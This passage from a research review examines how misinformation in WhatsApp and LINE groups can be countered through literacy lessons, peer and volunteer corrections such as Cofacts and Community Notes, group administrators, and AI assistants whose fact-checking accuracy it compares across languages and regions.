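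The lessons raised correct judgements of AI-made images by up to 13 percentage points without lowering trust in real ones. Earlier lessons were less successful. Geissler and colleagues cite two studies in which tips about AI-made images or faces also made people worse at recognising real ones, and another in which training on synthetic faces left people only slightly better than chance.

In a chat where 1% of images are AI-made, as in Uttar Pradesh in 2024, a gain of 13 points would help people catch one or two more of the ten fakes in every thousand images. If the same lesson led them to doubt one more real image in a hundred, they would wrongly reject about ten more real images per thousand. With around 200 people in each group, the American trial could easily have missed a loss that small. Its finding that trust in real images held up is encouraging, but does not guarantee that such lessons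 would do more good than harm in a group with few fakes.

Lessons about visible flaws also go out of date as generators improve. It may be harder to teach people to spot fakes in videos than in still images. In *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) showed ten-second clips to 1,361 people in Switzerland, who struggled to identify high-quality deepfakes from what they could see.

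A trial in Lahore focuses on people much more like those who rely on closed groups. Ali, Qazi and Raza (2023), in *Countering Deepfake Misinformation Among Low Digital Literacy Populations*, planned to recruit 2,800 people and compare four lessons. The first tells people that deepfakes exist and that accuracy matters. The second gives tips for spotting fake news, including deepfakes. The third explains the strategies that misinformation creators use, and the fourth teaches people to use a fact-checking service. The trial appears to be connected to the Lahore experiment on cloned voices.

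The comparison between the second and fourth lessons would be especially useful, because a person who knows how to ask a fact-checker does not need to see or hear the flaw. The main outcome is the share of true and false stories that people classify correctly, so a lesson that only makes people more suspicious should not count as a success. The registration, last updated in January 2024, lists no results.

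*Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante, 2025) is a registered experiment with about 150,000 subscribers to a news organisation, some of whom get an article on spotting deepfake videos. It tracks their reading and subscriptions, so it could show whether worry about fakes leads people to established news. *Impact of Using Generative AI based Podcasts for Countering Misinformation* (Ali and Qazi, 2025) is a registered trial of a ten-minute critical-thinking lesson that Google's NotebookLM generates as a podcast. If the podcast works, lessons could become much cheaper to produce, at least in languages NotebookLM handles well. The South African results suggest that getting people to listen would still be difficult.

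### From doubting a message to acting on it

Literacy training is attractive mainly because a trained reader can reject a false message on her own, without a tipline. But the untrained people in her group benefit only if she acts on her doubt.

There is some evidence that training affects what people pass on. In South Africa, people who got the text messages or the sympathetic podcast reported sharing about 0.11 SD less content from social media. The trained students in Bihar said they would be less likely to share misinformation from a friend, and reported checking facts more often. These results are all self-reported, and students who have just finished a course on misinformation know which answers are expected.

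Amar and colleagues therefore added two choices that required students to give something up. In a lottery, students could pick a subscription to a serious newspaper or to a popular entertainment magazine. They could also volunteer as "truth ambassadors" to help local government counter false rumours in a crisis. Overall, the course had no significant effect on these choices. It had an effect among boys, but the difference between boys and girls on this measure could be due to chance.

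The course did not make students more willing to correct a friend, even though one class included practice in doing so. Related attitudes improved only among boys, although girls had become just as good as boys at telling true from false. In rural Bihar, a girl who contradicts people in public may face worse consequences than a boy would.

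## Correction by group members and volunteers

A group member who has learned to doubt a forwarded message still has to decide whether to say so in front of the others. WhatsApp cannot correct the message for her, and Ng and Neyazi (2023) point out that the burden of correcting falsehoods in messaging apps therefore rests on users. The others may believe a neighbour sooner than a fact-checker's website because they know her, but she has to go on living near the person she contradicted.

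### Contradicting an elder or a friend

When a niece tells the family group that her uncle has passed on a hoax, he loses face, and she may too. Udupa and Wasserman write in *Lived Encryptions*, the introduction to a collection of WhatsApp research that draws heavily on ethnography, that people in Kenya and South Africa see correcting a dubious message from a relative or fellow church member as impolite or disrespectful to elders. They argue that the warmth of these groups helps falsehoods spread. An elder's rumour goes unchallenged, and other members may take the silence for agreement.

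IJNet's *Taiwanese Cofacts fact-checks information on LINE* reports that young people in Taiwan often find it awkward to confront older relatives who forward false messages. The problem also arises in places not known for deference to age. *What Explains the Spread of Misinformation in Online Personal Messaging Networks?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 102 people in Britain, attributes the spread partly to conflict avoidance.

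A member can avoid a public confrontation by correcting the sender privately. *Community-Driven Fact-Checking on WhatsApp* (Garimella, 2023) cites research in Singapore and Brazil that identified three responses to a false message: correcting it in the group, correcting the sender privately, and doing nothing. A private correction spares the sender's feelings, but in a group of 104 it leaves the other 102 members with the false message and no correction.

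People risk less embarrassment among strangers, but groups of strangers seem to be worse places to get information. In two nationally representative surveys in Brazil, people in groups where they had no personal ties reported more exposure to misinformation and believed more of it (Kalogeropoulos and Rossini, 2025, *Unraveling WhatsApp group dynamics to understand the threat of misinformation*). This is a correlation, and people who already like rumours may be more likely to join such groups.

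### How often members speak up

Garimella searched for corrections in two collections of Indian chats, one from 725 public groups around the 2019 election and the other from 417 private groups in Uttar Pradesh. The public groups were made up largely of strangers who supported the same party, while the party workers in the private groups mostly knew each other. He looked for the word "fake" in several languages and spellings, and annotators checked whether the message it referred to was false. They found 1,250 corrections in the public groups and 84 in the private ones, or about one for every five private groups over nine months.

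Using a random tenth of the images, Garimella estimated that about 11% of false images in the private groups drew a correction. Those groups had roughly 73 users each, and a correction from any one of them was enough. If members decide independently, 11% implies that each had about a one in 600 chance of correcting a given false image. If that chance rose to one in 100, about half of the false images would draw a correction. The estimate leaves out private messages to the sender, which nobody could observe. Garimella and colleagues later studied viral messages in India, Indonesia and Colombia and found that attempts to correct anything were extremely rare.

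Nearly half of the corrections in the private groups were polite, along the lines of "This is fake brother". Others were just the word "fake", which newer messages soon pushed out of view. Across both collections, fewer than six corrections linked to a fact-checking website. Some people took offence. One poster demanded to know what the corrector hoped to achieve and insisted the story had been on television.

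Corrections did not visibly change the posting habits of the people corrected. They posted about as often in the week after a correction as in the week before, and 62% of those corrected in the private groups later posted at least one more false item. Garimella tracked the people who posted, so his data do not show whether other members learned from the corrections.

Members of party groups rarely questioned falsehoods that suited their own side. Garimella found only three corrections of such falsehoods in the private groups. Party groups are an unusual setting, though, and a family with mixed politics might argue more or avoid politics altogether.

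### What a short correction achieves

*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections on 3,000 people, 1,000 each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw no comments. A second saw short comments from other users debunking four of the false posts, and a third saw the same comments with links to a news organisation's fact-checks. Everyone then rated how accurate each post was and how likely they were to share it, from 0 to 3.

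| Change on the 0–3 scale | Belief, comment only | Belief, comment and link | Sharing, comment only | Sharing, comment and link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| India | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| United Kingdom | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

Only the two Indian results with a link were statistically significant. The comments had little to correct in Britain, where participants rated the false posts at about 0.9 on average without a comment, compared with about 1.5 in the other two countries.

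Adding a link lowered belief by a further 0.05 points across the three countries, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants could not click the links, but they saw a preview with the fact-check's title and source. The estimates for India are about twice as large with a link as without, so links may have a modest benefit there. The corrections had no detectable effect on belief in uncorrected posts, whether true or false.

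An earlier experiment in India had much more hopeful results. In *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"*, Badrinathan and Chauchard (2023) tested peer corrections on about 5,100 people and found that the corrections substantially reduced belief in misinformation, including beliefs tied to group identity. Party loyalty did not consistently weaken the effect, and citing a source added little. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that an unsupported reply like the one in the title worked about as well as a correction based on a credible fact-check.

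In both experiments, adding a source made little difference, but the effect of the correction itself varied between them. Badrinathan worked on both. One possible reason for the difference is the setting. In the earlier study, as BOOM describes it, a peer expressed doubt in a WhatsApp group, while in the later one a user did so in a comment under a Facebook post. The rumours also differed, and people may have had firmer views on COVID-19 by March 2021 than on other subjects. Altay and colleagues had only about 330 people in each condition in each country, too few to detect very small effects reliably. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that used the same rumours and replies on both platforms.

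How far a correction spreads also depends on who sends it. Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues (2022), in *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp*, found that people passed on a debunk more often when it came from someone close to them or someone who shared their politics. Voice messages aroused more interest than text or images and corrected beliefs better. The best correction a member can get therefore looks like a voice message from someone close who shares the member's politics. But this is also the correction a member is least likely to get on a political rumour, because the person who could send it probably likes the rumour too. Garimella's three cases show how rarely such a person speaks up.

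If a bare expression of doubt, such as "I don't think that's true, bro", lowers belief as well as evidence does, it may work just as well against a true flood warning. Altay and colleagues placed corrections only under false posts, and Badrinathan and Chauchard report effects on belief in misinformation, so neither result shows how a mistaken correction affects belief in a true post. Mistaken corrections are fairly common. About a third of the messages Garimella's search found were not real corrections, and in many cases a member had called something fake because they disagreed with it. ThePrint suggests that WhatsApp could add a simple button for expressing doubt, but members of a political party's group would probably press it most often on news they disliked.

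### How Cofacts works

In Taiwan, a member who doesn't want to argue with an uncle can ask volunteers to do the checking. Cofacts, which members of the civic technology community g0v founded in 2017, handles messages from LINE, the country's main messaging app. Nieman Lab's *Line is another chat app rife with spam, scams, and bad information* (2018) and IJNet describe the basic process, and Zhao and Naaman (2023), in *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, fill in the details:

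1. A user forwards a doubtful message to the Cofacts chatbot.
2. The bot looks for the same message in its database and, if volunteers have already dealt with it, returns their reply.
3. A new message goes into the database, where other users can second the request.
4. A volunteer writes a reply and labels the message as containing misinformation, containing correct information, expressing an opinion or being impossible to check.
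5. Other users vote the reply up or down and can add replies of their own.
6. The bot sends the answer back to the user in LINE.

No editor merges competing replies into one verdict, so if volunteers disagree, the user may get several answers and has to weigh them herself. She can then post one in the family group, so that the contradiction comes from a stranger rather than from her.

By July 2021, Cofacts had collected more than 60,000 requests and 55,000 answers. Volunteers had labelled 44.9% of their replies as about misinformation and 22.2% as about correct information.

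### Volunteers compared with professionals

Zhao and Naaman compared Cofacts with two professional services, MyGoPen and the Taiwan FactCheck Center. They used software to find claims that both sides had dealt with within 45 days of each other. These matches covered 46.4% of the professional articles but only 2.4% of the Cofacts replies, mostly because Cofacts had answered much more.

Cofacts volunteers answered before professional fact-checkers in 754 (86%) of the 879 cases where no professional article existed when the request arrived. Counting by calendar day, the volunteers answered on an earlier day in 618 cases, the same day in 196 and a later day in 65. When professionals had already covered a claim, the median Cofacts reply took 17 minutes. When no professional ever covered it, the median was about 12 hours, still much quicker than the roughly three days that fact-checks took on the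 Indian tiplines in 2021.

Zhao and Naaman compared volunteers' verdicts with those of professionals on claims that volunteers had judged first and that both groups had clearly rated true or false. The two groups agreed on 317 of 321 claims, or 98.8%. This figure overstates the volunteers' skill because professionals rated 309 of the claims false, so someone who called every claim false would have scored 96.3%.

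| | Professionals: true | Professionals: false |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers: true | 12 | 4 |
| Volunteers: false | 0 | 305 |

The most important test is whether volunteers can recognise a true message. It rests on 16 messages that volunteers called true, four of which professionals called false. Even these four were not clear mistakes. In one, the two sides gave different verdicts on a haze warning because they wrote at different times, and in another they cited similar evidence about a church but chose different labels. The result is good evidence that volunteers rarely accept a hoax that professionals would later debunk. It provides little evidence about claims that professionals never examine, which make up most of what Cofacts receives.

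Volunteers wrote proportionally more about scams and party politics, and professionals more about COVID-19 and other medical questions, though the overall mix of topics did not differ significantly. Seven Taiwanese graduate students rated 40 pairs of articles on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. They found the professionals' articles more persuasive (4.14 against 3.83) and more objective (4.16 against 3.79), but the volunteers' articles clearer (4.24 against 4.01). Readers with less schooling might value clarity more than these students did.

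Taiwan has far better access to fact-checking than most places where people depend on closed groups. LY Corporation's *How Accurate Is This Information?* (2025) describes a fact-checking account that LINE itself runs there. The same article cites a ranking by the V-Dem Institute in Sweden that put Taiwan first in the world for false information from abroad for 11 years in a row. Zhao and Naaman think this threat and Taiwan's strong tradition of civic technology help explain why people volunteer.

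### Auntie Meiyu, a bot inside the group

A Cofacts user has to doubt a message and ask about it, and most people never do. Auntie Meiyu, another Taiwanese bot, removes both steps. Users add it to a LINE group like any other member. According to its website, it replies in the group with verified information only when someone posts questionable information. Members can also write to it privately.

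With this design, a niece doesn't have to contradict her uncle herself, because the bot does it. Its name suggests an older woman, whom the family might forgive for interrupting. The correction also reaches everyone in the group at once, including people who never doubted the message. But the uncle still loses face in front of his relatives, perhaps more than if his niece had written to him alone, and he may ask who invited the bot.

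A bot can answer in a group only if it receives the group's messages. Relatives who would never let a company read their conversation may not realise that one member has allowed this by adding the bot. When the bot doesn't reply to a message, the message may be sound, or the software may have no record of it, which will often happen with a local rumour or a newly made voice note. Members who have seen the bot catch ten hoaxes might reasonably but wrongly trust an eleventh that it doesn't flag.

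### Why Community Notes needs raters who disagree

Community Notes began as Birdwatch on Twitter, now X. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's. The software displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, because a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide what counts as misleading.

In simplified form, the software predicts each rating like this:

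rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

It works out everyone's leaning from past ratings, without asking how they vote. Suppose raters belong to two camps, with leanings of +1 and −1, and that the baseline and generosity are zero. Nine raters from the first camp give a note 1, for helpful, and one rater from the second gives it 0. The note has 90% support. But a helpfulness of 0.5 and a leaning of 0.5 explain all ten ratings, since 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 is 0. If eight in ten raters from each camp like another note, its leaning is zero and its helpfulness is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, only the second note appears. (The real software also discounts notes with few ratings.)

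The rule blocks many partisan notes, but also many accurate ones. In *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that many notes never appear because they don't win support across viewpoints, while others appear too late to stop the early spread. Notes that do appear have measurable effects, including fewer reposts.

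Languages with few raters have a worse problem. If each rater rates one note in 50, a note gets about 200 ratings in a language with 10,000 raters but only two in a language with 100. Two ratings cannot show agreement across a divide, and the software may be unable to estimate the raters' leanings if they have rated little before. A small community may also be split along lines of clan, caste or region that are unrelated to the divisions the software has inferred from larger communities.

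How often this happens in practice is poorly documented. Of the 21 studies that Brandtzaeg and colleagues reviewed, 13 dealt with Community Notes or Birdwatch, 11 came from North America or focused on the United States, and the regional breakdown has no entry for Africa. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) also warns that when a system covers some communities well and others barely at all, unlabelled posts in the neglected communities can start to look verified. This warning extends an experiment in which labels on some false headlines made unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Altay and colleagues looked for a similar effect from user comments and did not find one, so the risk is plausible but unproven.

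Community Notes cannot work in an encrypted chat in its current form. X can attach a note to a single public post, but WhatsApp has no such post and cannot show a private video to raters. The members of a group could rate the video themselves, but if 2% of a 104-member group took part, there would be only two raters, probably related and probably of the same opinion. A note that needs agreement between opponents is also unlikely to be approved in a political party's group. Cofacts can check private messages because users send them out of the chat, but its answers go only to people who ask.

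### Group administrators as moderators

Unlike other members, administrators can remove people, delete messages or close the group to everyone else's posts. Gondwe found that members of South Africa's political groups also tended to believe what administrators posted. This makes administrators promising correctors. In the private Indian groups, they made about one in five of the corrections Garimella found. But administrators also posted misinformation, and some removed members for sharing true information that went against the group's politics.

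For *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 WhatsApp group administrators in India for about an hour each. They had the administrators draft rules for their groups with Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, and then comment on mock-ups of software that would flag messages and warn offenders.

How administrators governed their groups depended on how well the members knew each other. Administrators of university groups posted written rules, pinned them and warned people in public. A housing society in Chennai with 400 members banned political posts and misinformation but allowed personal news. Families and groups of friends rarely had written rules, and one man expected his friends to mock him if he posted any. When a relative shared misinformation, one family administrator privately explained the problem and asked the relative to delete the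 post. This is kind and works if the relative agrees, but people who have already read the post may never learn why it disappeared.

Many administrators do very little. Those who ran large groups could not keep up with the messages, and passive ones stepped in only after a disruption or a complaint. A woman who ran a large group of mostly male computer science students said that men who broke the rules might harass her if she wrote to them, so she would rather have software do it. A few administrators of close-knit groups also liked the idea, because software could play the "bad cop" with an elderly relative. Others found this cold, and one called it "AI censorship" of his friends.

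Almost all of them refused to share members' political views, health information or addresses with the software, and many felt they had no right to let it read the chat unless the members agreed. They were more comfortable letting it look only at links, for example to check whether a news story was false. Adding a bot like Auntie Meiyu to a group raises the same question of consent, and one administrator cannot agree on behalf of everyone else.

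Nayak and colleagues recruited their 20 participants partly through acquaintances. All were between 20 and 40 years old and had a degree or were studying for one. They reacted to mock-ups, so the study shows what they would want, not what happens when software warns people. Rules also solve only part of the problem, because an administrator who bans misinformation still has to find out whether the message about the kidnappers is true.

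### What volunteers need

Cofacts suggests that a community can manage with very few volunteers if they are devoted enough. By 2021, 1,823 people had answered at least one request, but nine accounts had written about 81% of the replies. The most active account had written over 29,000, close to 20 a day for four years. Few factory workers in Pakistan or farmers in Bihar could spare that much time. Relying on so few people also makes the system fragile, because Cofacts would have lost nearly half its replies if the most active account had stopped.

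Volunteers also organise outside Taiwan. Mafindo in Indonesia grew from a Facebook community into one of the country's largest fact-checking outlets, and joined Meedan's tipline project in 2021. Meedan describes its network as including teachers, farmers, government employees and entrepreneurs. But Indonesian has many speakers, and a language with 50,000 would have far fewer people among whom to find nine tireless volunteers.

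Volunteers may still be the only realistic choice for a small language, since nobody will pay a newsroom to publish in it. They can also translate existing fact-checks. Cofacts volunteers sometimes summarised articles from Snopes, an American fact-checking site, in Chinese. Translation works for hoaxes that circulate around the world, but not for local rumours, such as one about a clinic.

Volunteers also need sources to cite. In 897 of the matched pairs, a professional article already existed when the Cofacts request arrived, and in 454 of them, about half, the reply just linked to MyGoPen or the Taiwan FactCheck Center. Zhao and Naaman describe professionals as the manufacturers of knowledge and volunteers as its distributors. Where there are no professional fact-checkers, volunteers have to check claims themselves, for example by calling a clinic, and they depend on someone there answering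 and being willing to tell them the truth.

An open system also needs enough honest people to outnumber organised dishonest ones. Five partisans can do little harm among thousands of voters, but in a language with three regular volunteers, they could write most of the replies and vote down the rest.

In some places, the greatest obstacle to correction is fear. Udupa and Wasserman report that officials at checkpoints in Cameroon's English-speaking regions, where separatists are fighting the state, routinely search travellers' phones for "incendiary" messages. A volunteer who collects rumours about the fighting to check them would be carrying such messages. An open database like Cofacts could also endanger people who submit messages for checking, if a forwarded message revealed which group it came from. Volunteers can write under false names, but a member who corrects something in a WhatsApp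 group does so with her phone number visible. Relatives abroad could write fact-checks more safely, though they would find it harder to learn what had happened locally.

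## How accurate AI assistants are at checking claims

A group member without a fact-checker or volunteer to ask can use an AI assistant, a chatbot built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. Assistants reply within seconds, at any hour and in dozens of languages. Good ones usually judge claims in English correctly if fact-checkers have already checked them. They are much less reliable on events a few hours old and on facts that few web pages record, so they tend to be least reliable where people have nobody else to ask.

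### From question to answer

Suppose a woman in Kano, in northern Nigeria, receives a message in Hausa claiming that a nearby clinic is giving children expired vaccines. She pastes it into an assistant and asks if it is true. The assistant identifies the claim, searches the web, weighs the pages it finds and writes an answer. If it doesn't search, or finds nothing, it has only what the model learned in training, which ended before the rumour began.

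An AI assistant can go wrong from the start by reading a message too loosely. If the message says a particular clinic is using expired vaccines, and the assistant searches only for "expired vaccines", it may find a true story from another country and wrongly treat it as confirmation.

The search may also fail because no page about the clinic exists. Even when evidence exists, search software has more trouble finding it in African languages. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested several programs on health claims in English and ten African languages, including Hausa. Each program was given a claim and the article that settles it, then scored on how high it ranked the right sentences, with 1 as a perfect score. The best score was 0.79 in English, but the best average for the African languages was 0.41. The articles were translations of one another, so their content can't explain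 the gap. Commercial assistants use their own search engines, which may do better.

Next, the assistant has to weigh the evidence it found. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small models fact-checkers' articles with the verdicts removed, then changed details in the sentences most relevant to each claim. On English claims, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, fell from 80.0% to 16.8%. Adding unrelated sentences lowered accuracy much less. Larger models may be harder to fool, but any assistant is easier to mislead when it has few pages to compare. For example, if the only page about the clinic repeats the rumour, the assistant won't find anything that contradicts it.

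Finally, an assistant's answer may not show how little it found. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined Grok's replies to X users in January and February 2026. Only 30.4% named or linked to a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence. An assistant may also treat a lack of reports as a sign that a claim is false. That is reasonable for an explosion in central London, which dozens of outlets would cover within the hour, but not for a clinic that no journalist has visited. The best answer for the woman in Kano might be that nobody has published anything about the claim and that she should call the clinic.

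### Grok and Perplexity on X

The largest study of assistants in real use covers X, an open platform where users can tag a bot under a public post and ask whether it is true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests from February to September 2025. Users sent these to Grok, the assistant built by Elon Musk's company xAI, and to Perplexity, an AI search engine. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events.

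People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as did professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters in earlier research.

When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. Renault and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts.

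| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok's public bot and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's public bot and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

Fact-checkers sometimes disagree with each other, which limits how high a bot can realistically score. If two call a post false and a third calls it misleading, no answer can match all three. A bot exactly as good as another fact-checker would score about 64%. Both bots scored significantly lower than that, but these figures don't mean that they were wrong about nearly half the posts.

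A bot could beat 64% by always siding with the majority of fact-checkers. A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, gives enough detail to estimate the margin. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. If at least two of them agreed on every post, they must have been unanimous on about 39% of posts and split two to one on the other 61%. A bot that always matched the majority would then score about 80% (0.39 + 0.61 × 2/3). Grok-3 scored 57.9%, far below 80% but close to the fact-checkers' 59.3% agreement with one another.

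The original comparison also included versions of Grok that software developers use through an API. These agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and did not differ significantly from the humans. Perhaps the public bot does worse because it has to reply quickly and briefly. A score for one Grok product may not apply to others.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a bot's fact-check changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

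People's feelings about Grok or Musk may explain this better than the politics of chatbots in general. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that chatbots lowered trust in false headlines equally well whether or not readers thought the chatbot shared their politics. It also found that wrong or inconclusive answers from chatbots changed people's trust in news, so an assistant that persuades as well as a professional can do harm when it is wrong.

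### The first hours of a conflict

During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, social media users turned to a chatbot to check what they were seeing and met more falsehoods, according to *Hey chatbot, is this true?*, an AFP report in The Star. The Indian site The Quint looked at replies from Grok and Perplexity on X and concluded that they "don't really work" (*Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?*).

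The conflict was short, which helps explain the errors. Indian tiplines took three days to produce a fact-check in 2021. At that pace, a fact-check of a video from the first morning would have come out as the fighting was ending. Until then, an assistant that searched for the video would mostly have found other people's posts and early reports, many of them mistaken, and statements from two governments that had reasons to mislead.

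The same problem appeared a month later, in the first days of the war between Israel and Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), which covers about 130,000 posts, describes inaccurate and contradictory answers from Grok.

Newer models still make such mistakes. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking several assistants a neutral question about each claim just before publishing its fact-check, and again afterwards. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. In five months it listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Grok, for instance, misidentified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as footage of Tel Aviv under Iranian attack.

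Two of the errors suggest that assistants may misinterpret content from communities they have little data on. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok mistook a Bengali-language campaign video by a Green Party candidate for a victory celebration, and Grok mistook a Gujarati community event in Blackburn for a council meeting.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so its list of errors can't be used to calculate an error rate. Many of the errors concern pictures and videos, which are harder for assistants than written claims. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, and by then the assistant could find fact-checks that did not exist when the reporters first asked. OpenAI also objected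 to testing through an API, and said that the questions contained links to posts rather than the pictures themselves. These are fair criticisms, though on X the API versions of Grok did better.

### Languages and regions

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages. Professional fact-checkers had already judged every claim. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and had no web search, so the scores are out of date. The researchers asked simple questions such as "Is this true?" in the language of the claim, and also tried detailed instructions in English. They counted an answer as a verdict only if it clearly called the claim true or false.

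Small models gave verdicts far more often than their accuracy justified. The table compares o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Its numbers are calculated from how often each model gave a verdict and how often those verdicts were right. The Llama numbers are rough because they combine its highest rate of giving verdicts with its approximate accuracy.

| Per 100 claims | Right | Wrong | No clear verdict |
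|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 35 | 12 |

Checking 1,000 claims cost $88.75 with o1-preview and $0.08 with Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B misled people about three times as often, but its low price would have attracted organisations with little money.

The models' verdicts were up to 4.3% less accurate for Hindi and Portuguese than for English. Region made more difference than language. Five of the models were 6.2% to 12.1% less accurate on claims about the Global South than on claims about the Global North, while GPT-4o's drop of 3.9% could have been due to chance. The larger models also gave 22% to 28% fewer verdicts on claims about the Global South, so users asking about those claims were more likely to get no clear answer.

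Published fact-checks are also a poor sample of the claims people ask about. Qazi and colleagues drew their sample from 137,393 fact-checked claims, 91% of which were false. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a clear verdict on posts that X users questioned in early 2026, it called 51.4% of them true. If those verdicts were roughly right, an assistant that called everything false would score 91% on the fact-checkers' archive but about 49% on those X posts. Qazi and colleagues reduced this problem by including 2,033 true claims in their sample of 5,000.

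Tests from late 2026 include much stronger models. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics in five languages, again without web search. They also asked matching questions about Britain and the United States. The table shows the percentage of Nigerian questions that each of four models answered correctly.

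| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |

The first three models scored 66% to 79% on the British and American questions in English. Asking in a Nigerian language affected these models' scores much less than asking about Nigeria did. When the researchers let all eight models answer in English, the average changed by less than two points in any language, so the models lacked the facts and weren't just struggling to express them in Yorùbá. Two models that developers had adapted to African languages did no better, but both were small.

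Few rumours are about fertility rates, and Claude Opus 5 did far better on other subjects. On English questions about all 54 African countries, it got 98% right on politics and 96% on culture, but 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the statistics are hard because they are in tables inside PDF reports, and they expect searching those tables to work better than more training. The test therefore shows what an assistant knows from training, which it relies on when its search fails. That knowledge is unlikely to help with a rumour about a clinic, because such a rumour is more obscure than any national statistic.

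Shah's results seem at first to contradict these, because translation helped a lot. Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.9% on Romanian claims and 50.5% after software had translated them into English. For Greek, the score rose from 24.7% to 64.2%. But Shah gave the models the evidence, so their difficulty was in reading it, which translation can ease. It cannot supply a fact that the model has never met. (Nearly all of Shah's claims were false, and the scores largely count how often a model answered "refuted". Some of the low scores may therefore reflect caution rather than belief in the false claim.)

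Azime and colleagues also tested whether models could judge claims in ten African languages when given the right article. There were three possible verdicts, so guessing would score about 33%. Most mid-sized open models did little better than that, though Gemma 3 27B came close to 60%. Adding the exact sentences that settled the claim often made no difference. Showing the models three solved examples helped much more, and raised AfriqueQwen-14B from 34% to 77%. The examples evidently clarified the task for that model, which could judge claims better than its first score suggested, but an ordinary user who types "is this true?" doesn't provide any.

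The language problem remains when models read images as well as text. *ORBIT* (2026) tested small models of this kind. When the claim was in English, Gemma 4 was right 48.1% of the time with English evidence but only 35.3% with evidence in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia.

All these scores come from written claims or questions, sorted by language. An assistant has to turn a voice note into text before checking it, and a mistake in a name or number can change the claim. Many people also mix languages, such as Hindi and English, within a sentence, and good scores in each language do not guarantee a good answer to a mixed-language question.

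### How far assistants depend on fact-checkers

AI assistants check claims most accurately when someone has already published the answer. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, had rated on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Its score weights the six ratings equally, and a perfect score is 1.

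In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.27 when it checked claims from memory. A related model with web search scored about 0.77. When the researchers gave GPT-4o without search the nine PolitiFact summaries that best matched each claim, it scored 0.90. Models designed to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average than ordinary ones, so longer reasoning did not make up for missing evidence. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, did worse with search than without it, and hardly ever linked to a source.

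The summaries behind the 0.90 score each included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was almost always among them, so a model only had to pick it out and copy the rating. The score therefore shows that an assistant can pass on a published fact-check, but not that it can work out the answer from good evidence. All the models tested are now out of date, and newer ones probably search better.

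Later assistants did better in a small test. In *Althea* (2026), ChatGPT, running GPT-5, reached the right verdict on all ten English claims, Google's AI Mode on nine and Perplexity on eight. Ten claims are too few to rank the tools. An assistant that is right three-quarters of the time would get all ten right in about one in 18 such tests. The assistants could also look up the answers, because fact-checkers had already judged these claims.

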